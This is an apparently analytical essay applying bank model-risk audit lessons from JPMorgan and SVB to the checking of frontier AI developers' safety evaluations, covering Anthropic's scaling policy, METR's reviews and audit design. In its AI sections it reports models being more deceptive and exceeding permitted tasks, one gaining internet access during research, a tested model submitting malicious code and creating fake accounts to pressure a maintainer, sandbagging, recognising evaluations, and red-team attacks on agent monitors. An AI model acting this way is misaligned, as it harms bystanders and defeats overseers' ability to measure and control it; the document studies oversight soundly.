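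The examiners issued their finding on the model on November 15, under the heading of interest rate risk simulation and modelling. The Federal Reserve's published list of findings gives it the less urgent label, a "matter requiring attention". Five weeks earlier, the examiners had given the more urgent label to two findings on staff access to computer systems. Those problems may well have been serious, but the interest-rate finding, issued less than four months before SVB failed, was much closer to what destroyed the bank.

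To test the deposit assumption, an auditor would have had to ask what evidence there was that these customers would stay when rates rose. Recalculating the result would not have helped, because correct arithmetic could still have produced a wrong answer. Much of this testing is ordinary audit work. The auditor could have checked which years the deposit study covered, how many of the current customers had been with the bank in those years, and whether anyone independent of the managers responsible for the limit had reviewed the change. By the autumn, the auditor could also have compared the assumption with the deposits that had left.

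The final step is deciding whether four years is too long, which takes judgement because there may be no data to settle it. An auditor without experience of bank deposits would find it hard to argue with a consultant's study. But the auditor could still have told the board that the bank had got back within its limit by changing an assumption, and that there was little evidence for the new assumption.

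### Paper trails and technical errors

An auditor without technical skill could have detected many of the failures at the two banks. The table shows the least demanding audit work that could have exposed each failure, using the four levels of depth described earlier, which range from reading documents to building an alternative model.

| Failure | Bank | Least demanding work that could have exposed it |
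|---|---|---|
| Limits left unchanged after the new model halved the risk figure | JPMorgan | Reading documents |
| Too little back-testing before approval | JPMorgan | Reading documents |
| Automation promised but not delivered | JPMorgan | Tracing the action plan |
| Frequent, poorly controlled changes to spreadsheets | JPMorgan | Tracing a change |
| Division by the sum instead of the average | JPMorgan | Re-performing one calculation |
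| Limit breach ended by a new assumption | SVB | Reading limit reports beside the record of model changes |
| Deposits assumed to stay too long | SVB | Judging the evidence on depositors, with expert help |

An auditor could have found five of the seven failures by reading or tracing, which is encouraging for audit departments that have few statisticians. Technical depth still matters, because the other two failures are the ones that made the risk figures misleading. An auditor who reported only that JPMorgan's automation was late would probably have been given a new deadline, and the office would have kept using the faulty formula until then. Managers find it harder to delay a fix when an auditor shows them that a number is wrong.

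The two cases also call for different skills. An accountant with a calculator could have worked out the correct answer for the JPMorgan formula. Auditing the SVB assumption in April 2022 would have meant judging the strength of the evidence, since there was no right answer to check it against. An audit department therefore needs to be able to do more than repeat calculations.

Both errors also made the bank look safer when it was over a limit. This matches the pattern economists found across many banks, but two cases chosen because they ended badly add little statistical evidence for it.

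### Whether audit was the main problem

Internal audit arguably played a minor part in both failures. At JPMorgan, traders in the Chief Investment Office built the position, their managers let them, and senior executives raised the limit. The bank's own summary of July 2012 called the office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems poor. The bank's task force and the Senate subcommittee wrote far more about traders, managers and risk staff than about auditors.

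The supervisors also missed chances to scrutinize the office. According to the Senate subcommittee, the bank told the OCC in January 2012 that a new model would cut the office's value at risk by 44%, and the OCC did not ask why. The Federal Reserve OIG (2014) found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York planned to examine the office in 2008 and again in 2010 but carried out neither examination.

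The case for blaming others is stronger still at SVB. In its review, the Federal Reserve listed first among the causes that the board and management failed to manage their risks. It then criticised its own staff for not fully appreciating the bank's weaknesses and not doing enough about those they found. PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* quotes a passage of the review saying that the bank kept good supervisory ratings even as conditions worsened. Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB’s Interest Rate Risk* reports that the Federal Reserve's inspector general also concluded that examiners should have looked closely at what rising rates would do to SVB's bonds.

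Managers at SVB already knew that the bank was over its limit, and they changed the assumption. A better audit report might have been ignored, as other warnings were. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Unflinching’ Fed panel report reveals causes of Silicon Valley Bank’s downfall*.

This argument is right about who was mainly responsible, but it fits JPMorgan less well. Nobody in authority seems to have known about the faulty formula while the traders were building the position, so an auditor who found it would have given managers new information. The Federal Reserve also faulted JPMorgan's senior managers for not reporting problems to the board, which left it unable to consider them properly. Internal audit is supposed to inform the board when managers don't. An auditor can't force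 directors to act, but once the auditor has told them plainly that a new formula or assumption has brought the bank back under its limit, they can't claim they didn't know.

### The cases that stay confidential

Generalising from JPMorgan and SVB is risky because the public record is heavily weighted towards disasters. US supervisors normally keep their findings about individual banks confidential. The Federal Reserve published its findings on SVB after the bank had failed, and much of what outsiders know about JPMorgan's auditors comes from a Senate investigation that followed a huge loss.

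The errors that auditors catch in time rarely become public. Other banks may have had auditors as weak as SVB's and lost nothing, because they held shorter-term bonds or their depositors were slower to withdraw. The comparison with similar banks implies that they had about ten open findings each on average, but it doesn't show how serious those findings were or how many of the banks also had poor auditors.

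Hindsight distorts the cases in another way. Investigators at JPMorgan knew there was a loss to explain and could spend months on one model. An auditor in February 2012 would have had hundreds of other models to check, and this model had just passed its review.

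## How AI developers' evaluations are produced and checked today

Outsiders learned only after the losses how the checks at JPMorgan and SVB had failed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has let outside reviewers publish criticism of its risk assessments while customers were still using the models assessed. With those reviews and the company's safety policy, an outsider can trace a measurement from the concern that prompted it to the release decision and see what evidence each checker had.

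### From a threat to a release decision

The process starts with a threat, a way an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, covers four threats. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI models that sabotage the organisations relying on them. The fourth is that AI models could speed up AI research so much that all the other dangers arrive very quickly.

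Anthropic sets a capability threshold for each threat. AI models would cross the threshold for automated research if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if they caused a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. An acceleration is dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects progress at least twice as fast as normal, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The normal rate is roughly the fastest that lasted for three generations of AI models before AI contributed much to the research.

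A developer progressing at twice the normal rate makes two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally make training nine times as effective each year, that developer's training becomes 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective in a year, not 18 times.

Anthropic's own experts then choose the tasks, elicit the AI model's abilities and score the results. The policy does not fix in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because Anthropic thinks AI is developing too fast for that. Tests do stop being useful as models improve. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

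Anthropic also tracks progress with an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. Elicitation affects this index too. If staff put less effort into getting good scores from older models than from newer ones, the index will overstate the improvement between them.

The experts then turn the evidence into an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight main claims to argue that sabotage is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first is that the AI models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A test score supports one or two of these claims, and somebody still has to judge whether the whole argument holds.

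The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make that judgement. Above them are the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors.

| Link at Anthropic | Who does the work | Who may object | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and capability threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose policy changes | The Trust, which the board consults | Board |
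| Task set, elicitation, scoring | Internal experts | Colleagues who comment on the draft report | The policy names no separate decision-maker |
| Judgement and report | Internal experts | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer weigh the report | Board and Trust, which normally learn of the decision afterwards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

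The last row has an exception. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' AI models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves.

The experts who run the tests are closest to a bank's first line of defence. The colleagues who criticise the draft resemble the second line but have little formal standing, since they can only object. Their comments do go to the chief executive and then to the board and the Trust, and at least 200 employees receive the full report. If managers ignore an objection, the people above them therefore still have a record of it, which some bank validators cannot count on.

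The Responsible Scaling Officer is harder to match to a role in a bank, because the officer oversees the policy, interprets it, and approves releases under it. A bank's auditors would object if its head of validation also approved loans. Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can at least report it to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, and the board gets a quarterly update on such reports.

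In August, Anthropic used its own AI model Claude Mythos 5 as an unusual extra reviewer of the draft report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure of the model's conflict of interest. No human could search that much material so quickly, but the review can't count as an independent check because Mythos 5 was one of the models the report assessed.

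OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group is a second line that can only make recommendations, though some of the company leaders on it may want the model released. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets Californian and EU rules. The framework also covers some AI models that only staff use, where the risk is that the model gets around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) still treats the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

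### Releases that test results stopped

OpenAI shelved an AI model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether an AI model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

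Shelving a planned release is expensive, so this is good evidence that a bad result can change a decision at OpenAI. The result concerned how a model tends to behave, not what it can do, but the company had already delayed parts of the original Astra over a capability finding. Neither case shows how often bad results lead to changes. An auditor would want the full list of release reviews to check this, just as the imaginary bank's 58 approvals out of 60 were a reason to look more closely at its validators.

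OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The auditor would also want to know whether it passed the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed, with the same pass marks. If OpenAI had changed the tests between the two releases, there might be a good reason, but someone outside the release team should have approved the change.

Under the stricter steps in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), staff must now review an AI model before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an AI model is safe enough for a particular use. The review before internal use matters because an AI model can do damage before release. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable AI models from September 20 to October 1, after one of them gained limited access to the internet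 during research.

OpenAI says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing they require for safety monitoring during development at 20%. Managers are most tempted to relax burdensome controls later, so an auditor should check them again after the publicity has faded.

### What METR saw

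METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has produced most of the published outside reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. The evidence it could use has varied widely between reviews.

The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's reviewers read redacted and unredacted drafts, saw other internal material, and questioned staff. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, using the unredacted text and some further material, and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

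The next review, in May, was much more critical. Anthropic had concluded in February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, partly based on a survey of staff who used it. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument left out the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model could not do the research. A bank validator could similarly find that an estimate is probably right but that its documentation doesn't support it.

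The miscounted answer is a small error, but it shows why access matters, because no one could have noticed it from Anthropic's summary alone. Anthropic's case also rested on unpublished tests of research ability and on internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic had shared some of this unpublished evidence with METR during other work. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response to its criticism.

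*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on far less information. This METR review of the August report was published on October 20. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review still deserves little weight because it was light and the company could have suppressed it.

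The table compares METR's reviews with the levels of depth in a bank audit.

| METR's work | Evidence | Nearest depth in a bank audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, October 2025 | Drafts, internal material, answers from staff | Reading documents, with interviews |
| Sabotage risk, March 2026 | Unredacted report, other material | Reading documents |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Report, internal material including survey results | Reading, with some checking of results |
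| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal report only | Reading documents |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Re-performing selected calculations |
| Speed of research, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Making an alternative estimate |

METR has also tested controls directly. In March 2026 it reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October, a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on three weeks of doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises exposed vulnerabilities that were new to the testers. This kind of testing resembles a bank auditor's check that software rejects impossible entries, and it can be done without judging how dangerous the AI models are.

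### A speed-up of 1.97

According to the public version of Anthropic's August report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

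In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the AI models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's reviewers calculated from the figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

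The public sentence was not false if Anthropic's central estimate was right. But nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03, and the threshold was two. Bank auditors know to scrutinize a figure that falls just within a limit, such as a trading desk's count of exactly four exceedances.

This limit also affects how much outside checking Anthropic must accept. The policy requires external review only if a report covers an AI model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't assess the conclusion. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls the required level of capability a very high bar. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on the risk assessment, so the people whose work would be reviewed have a large say in whether the review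 is required.

There is no sign that Anthropic used the estimate to escape scrutiny, since it gave METR the private report anyway. The Trust is a further safeguard because, according to Anthropic, it has been able to request an external review since April 2026 and has had to approve the reviewers.

On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future AI models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had said only that it might soon meet the threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence, though Anthropic may have been about to change its view anyway.

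### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, and made their own estimate rather than relying only on the company's calculations. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 28 person-weeks, which would be a serious audit by a bank's standards, though the team was small for a company of Anthropic's size.

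The main published measurement compares how fast Anthropic's capability index rose before October 2025 with how fast it has risen since. METR estimated that the recent rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included AI models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Another is that Anthropic tunes its AI models less closely to the tests than other developers do. A bank auditor would check the first explanation by asking for the original test records of the older AI models, as the imaginary auditor asked for the 250 estimates the computer had stored each evening.

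METR thought that Anthropic was probably improving its AI models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Cotra points out that readers can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text.

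Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

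*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's account of what it saw, including data on the stages of training, scores for unreleased AI models, and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz wished for fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for the assessment. That seems reasonable, but unlike a bank's board, which can read everything its auditors found, the public has to take METR's word for the most important part.

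Later work should be easier to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can demand redactions only in narrow categories that it defined beforehand, such as customer data and details of how it builds its AI models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

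Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom supervisors place in large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison is badly wrong and that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has given METR, and that METR's people have close social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

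The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The point about independence is weaker than it looks. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it used free computing credits for the assessment, and twice in 2026 it published findings that embarrassed the company. A reviewer trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have reported the miscounted answer. METR therefore does much of a good validator's work, and some of an auditor's, from outside the company, but it can't demand a correction as a supervisor can.

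### Government testers in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests on AI models, sometimes before release, so it doesn't depend on a developer's account of the results. In July 2026 it was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 for cyberattack ability, with internet access on and the AI model's cyber safeguards off. The AI model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

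*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute then replayed the situation. Telling the AI model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when the testers asked it separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. An evaluation consisting only of questions would have given a reassuring result, and an auditor who re-performed it correctly would have confirmed that result, because the fault would be in the choice of test.

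This work is closest to independent validation, because the institute designs new tests and does not check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. It also has no power to block a release. The incident shows that testers need checking too, since their own set-up let an AI model reach a stranger's project. Repeating a test is also less useful if the AI model can tell it is being tested. In December the institute reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

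### Who reports to the board

A third line would examine the whole chain, including the people who comment on drafts, and report to the board. Two provisions of Anthropic's policy come close to this. The company regularly reviews how it is carrying out the policy, and about once a year it pays an outside firm to check whether it has kept its main procedural commitments.

The yearly check is limited to procedure. The reviewer could confirm that experts had asked for comments and that the chief executive had approved the report before publication, but the check would not cover the miscounted survey answer or the difference between 1.97 and "not yet by a factor of 2". The policy does not specify whether the reviewer reports to the board or to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reporting to the board would make the arrangement resemble a shallow internal audit by an outside firm, while reporting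 to the officer would make it closer to a second-line compliance check.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence in what AI developers had made public by December 2025 that outside checks extended beyond particular technical claims to governance or to compliance with safety policies. The paper also notes that internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Google and Meta very probably have auditors, who may already examine AI evaluations without anyone outside knowing.

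The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to requiring a third line. According to Gomez and colleagues, commitment 8 requires a signatory to make someone responsible for assessing whether it manages large-scale risks adequately, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The signatory can choose whether employees or outsiders do the assessment. EU banking law is much more specific about who must do the review and how often.

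In the United States, the pressure comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". These are different jobs, so a company could hire an excellent evaluator to test its AI models and still have no one auditing its own tests and decisions.

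*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The safety teams sound like a second line. The auditors will be outside the three lines unless a company has them report to its board in place of an internal audit department.

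Standards for the auditors themselves are also unsettled. OpenAI supports two California bills, one on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Until such rules exist, a company can decide what counts as a qualified auditor. The accord also schedules the hiring of auditors up to a month before the control standards. In 2011, supervisors gave bank auditors about a dozen tasks, but an auditor who starts at an AI developer this month will have to begin with the developer's own policy.

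## How an internal audit of AI evaluations could work

An auditor applying bank methods at an AI developer first has to decide whether the AI model or the evaluation corresponds to the bank model. The choice determines who counts as a validator, and therefore whose work the auditor should check.

### What corresponds to the bank model

The more obvious comparison treats the AI model as the bank model and the evaluation as its validation. One team trains the AI model, another tests it before customers rely on it, and the auditor checks that the testers were independent and thorough and that executives acted on the results. This comparison usefully implies that nobody should evaluate an AI model they helped to train.

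But a capability evaluation has a different purpose from validation. The validators at the imaginary bank test the default formula to see whether its estimates are good enough to lend on. OpenAI's testers wanted to know whether Astra could break into well-defended systems, not whether it worked as intended, and it would have been better if it had failed. The estimate that OpenAI used to choose safeguards also came from the evaluation rather than from Astra.

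On the other reading, the evaluation corresponds to the bank model. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance divided a bank model into three components: one that supplied data and assumptions, one that turned them into estimates, and one that presented the estimates in a form managers could use. In an evaluation, the first component is the tasks, the tools and the records of the AI model's attempts. The second is a scoring rule that turns these into a success rate, and the third is a report that compares that rate with a threshold. The old definition allowed inputs that consisted entirely of expert judgement, as long as the output was a number, so it would have covered a test in which biologists grade an AI model's answers.

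The Federal Reserve's 2026 definition fits less neatly because it excludes simple arithmetic, such as dividing 36 successes by 200 attempts. Neither definition binds AI developers, so this doesn't matter legally. But the exclusion helps show that the step someone should validate is the inference from "36 successes in 200 attempts" to "this AI model is not yet dangerous", not the division.

Researchers discuss that step as construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that tests only estimate an AI model's capabilities, and recommends the formal methods that psychologists use for personality traits, which also can't be observed directly. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the link between a measured quantity and the underlying ability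 as an assumption that needs its own validation. In its main example, a self-driving car company can accurately count how often its cars' automatic driving disengaged and still not know how safe they are, because a low count might only mean that the cars kept to quiet roads.

| In the bank | If the AI model is the bank model | If the evaluation is the bank model |
|---|---|---|
| Bank model | AI model | Tasks, elicitation and scoring |
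| Estimate | The AI model's answers and actions | A score to compare with a threshold |
| Developers | Staff who train the AI model | Staff who design and run the evaluation |
| Validators | Staff who run the evaluation | People who test the evaluation and had no part in it |
| Auditor's main question | Did the evaluation happen, and did anyone act on it? | Did anyone test the evaluation? |

Suppose independent staff ran the evaluation on time, and executives read the report and followed it. The auditor has nothing to criticise on the first reading, but on the second still has to ask who checked the scoring and what evidence connects a 20% success rate with real danger. If nobody checked and there is no evidence, that is the main finding, and the auditor should recommend that the developer appoint validators for its evaluations. The auditor should not do the validation personally, for the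 same reasons that bank auditors don't.

If an AI evaluation needs a validator, the validator's tests may need one too, and so on without end. Banks avoid this by having auditors sample the validators' work instead of adding another layer of validation. An AI developer could do the same.

The second reading is the better guide for an auditor because it requires someone to check the measurement itself. The first reading is still correct that the people who train an AI model shouldn't evaluate it.

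### Auditors in the room

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) gives four reasons why evaluations may be unreliable and suggests what auditors could do about each. One is that a developer may not test for a certain capability. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its evaluations and ask industry bodies what other developers test for. This is ordinary audit work, much like looking for models missing from a bank's inventory.

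He also suggests that auditors could try to predict later evaluation results from earlier ones. Laboratory results may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in real use, and these predictions would help executives judge how far to trust the tests. The people who train an AI model often evaluate it too, and they want to release it, so auditors could oversee discussions of the results and challenge biased interpretations. An AI model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so auditors with enough technical skill could test for deception themselves.

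A bank supervisor would have called most of this "validation" or "effective challenge". Suppose an auditor persuades the evaluators in March to count an ambiguous result as a failure. If the audit department reviews that decision in September, it has to judge its own auditor's argument. An auditor who attends the meeting without arguing mostly avoids this problem. Schuett also recommends attending meetings, along with interviews and document reviews, to find out whether staff follow the safety policy only superficially.

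The case for Schuett's broader role is strongest at a developer that has no real second line. If nobody else is independent enough to object, a strict rule against auditors taking part would leave them with no effective challenge to review. The developer could have one auditor do the challenging and another assess the framework, as the 2011 US guidance allowed, though it should treat this arrangement as temporary.

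Schuett's argument about the board doesn't depend on any of this. Outside directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from executives, who may tell the directors what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that report. At an AI developer, the executives might report that an AI model scored 18% against a threshold of 20%, and the auditor would tell the directors whether the 18% was reliable.

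Schuett also thinks auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who believes managers are ignoring a dangerous result could tell someone outside the management chain without taking secrets out of the company.

Schuett concedes that internal audit has drawbacks. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, testing and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months to that work. Senior managers can also gain informal influence over auditors who are formally independent. Few people know both auditing and AI, so he suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing.

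### Should auditors test AI models themselves?

Gomez and colleagues sort possible audits into three levels. A governance-level audit covers who makes decisions, what information they have, and whether anyone can overrule them. A system-level audit covers the controls around an AI model, such as monitoring and protection against theft. A model-level audit examines the AI model's behaviour, including its dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards hold up under attack. At a bank, validators would do this last kind of testing rather than internal auditors.

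The argument for doing it anyway is that the other audits can miss technical problems. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the credit-reporting company that hackers breached in 2017. Equifax had incident-handling policies and risk registers, but its staff had not patched known software flaws, which the hackers exploited. An auditor who read only the policies could have passed the company. Similarly, an auditor who reads only minutes at an AI developer could confirm that the right executives approved a report but miss that the score in it was wrong.

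However, Gomez and colleagues themselves rate model-level audits as the most expensive and disruptive of the three, and the quickest to go out of date, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they seem right. The bank's objection to auditors validating models also applies to auditors building new tests.

The disagreement is smaller than the labels make it seem. The paper's sample audit plan sets aside 100 days for evaluations of cyberattack ability, during which auditors would review test data, written methods and completed evaluations, and interview evaluators. In one sample check, they would confirm that the evaluators used rigorous elicitation and that the results reflect what the AI model can do. Most of this is an audit of the evaluation, which is the proper subject under the second reading too. Auditors could therefore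 do much of what Gomez and colleagues call model-level work while leaving new tests to the second line or to outsiders such as METR. They would run something on the AI model only to check a result already reported.

How much the auditors can conclude depends on what the developer lets them see. Gomez and colleagues borrow the audit profession's distinction between reasonable assurance, which requires enough evidence to support a firm conclusion, and limited assurance, which is all auditors can give with less evidence. Organisation charts and written procedures show how managers want the controls to work. Auditors need interviews and incident records to learn how the controls work in practice, and the technical records of a test to check its score. If the developer withholds this evidence, the auditors should tell the board that their assurance is limited and explain why.

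Security is the usual reason for withholding technical material. The most sensitive item is an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copied them would have the AI model. But an auditor can check a score from the logs of the attempts without access to the weights. For other sensitive material, Gomez and colleagues suggest time-limited access and secure rooms from which nothing can be copied. They favour a head of audit who is an employee and can bring in outside specialists, so that the most sensitive records stay with staff.

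Timing the audits is harder because auditors normally review high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days. A yearly audit could therefore miss two or three releases. Gomez and colleagues also describe quick reviews that take six to eight weeks and give limited assurance. Auditors could sensibly combine a full yearly audit of the evaluation process with a short check before each major release. The check would cover only things that can go wrong at the last moment, such as a late change to the AI model or an unanswered objection.

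### Lists, versions and thresholds

Developers will need an audit programme soon. The White House accord calls for "robust internal controls" as well as independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have set a January date for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), and directors will want audit results by then.

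The auditor can start with two inventories, one of AI models and one of evaluations. The main difficulty is keeping track of model versions. The 2011 bank guidance called for any variation of a bank model that needed its own validation to be listed separately and cross-referenced to the others. An AI developer has many such variations, because the same AI model may exist before and after safety training, with or without a web browser, and with more or less time to reason. The model inventory should also include versions that only staff use.

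To find AI model versions missing from the inventory, the auditor compares it with records that the training teams don't control, such as computing bills or logs of which models answered staff requests last month. If the logs contain 14 versions and the inventory lists 11, the other three may never have been evaluated.

The auditor next checks that the version the evaluators tested is the version the company released. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cryptographic comparison, in which a standard program reduces each file of weights to a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. If the codes match, the weights are the same. The auditor also has to compare the two versions' tools and time limits, because new tools or a longer time limit could make the released version more capable.

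The tested model can differ from the released one for legitimate reasons. OpenAI deliberately tests a version that rarely refuses, and developers often continue safety training after the main evaluation. When the versions differ, the auditor asks for a list of every change since the test and who judged that none of them could raise the score. If nobody made that judgment, the result applies only to the tested version, which customers don't use.

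Before they see any results, evaluators should set the threshold and write down whether it applies to attempts or to tasks. A threshold of 20% means very little if that isn't specified. Suppose an AI model succeeds on 18% of single attempts. If it got ten independent attempts at each task, it would succeed at least once on 1 − 0.82^10, or about 86%, of the tasks. Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are too hard for the model, so the true figure would be lower.

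The number of runs matters as much. Suppose the AI model's true success rate is 20%. In a single run of 200 attempts, chance alone will produce a score of 18% or less about 27% of the time. If the evaluators run the test three times and report the lowest score, that probability rises to about 61%. Evaluators can do this without being dishonest, because people look harder for mistakes in a run that gave an unwelcome result. The auditor therefore gets the list of runs from the computing system and asks what happened to those missing from the report.

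Anthropic's policy doesn't fix the tests in advance, but even there the experts could write down before each round of testing which results would lead them to recommend stronger safeguards. The auditor could then compare that note with what they recommended.

### Effort, objections and published claims

The evaluators should keep a record of elicitation that includes the prompts, tools, number of attempts, time limits, any extra training, and the working days people spent improving the AI model's performance. It should also show that they stopped for a good reason, such as the last three changes making no difference, rather than because of a release date.

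Judging whether the effort was enough is harder than checking that a record exists. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) called the science of evaluating advanced AI systems nascent and listed more reliable elicitation as an unsolved problem. Without an accepted standard, an auditor can compare the effort with the developer's own policy and with what the same team did for earlier AI models. If the evaluators spent 60 working days on the last AI model and nine on this one, they should be able to explain the difference.

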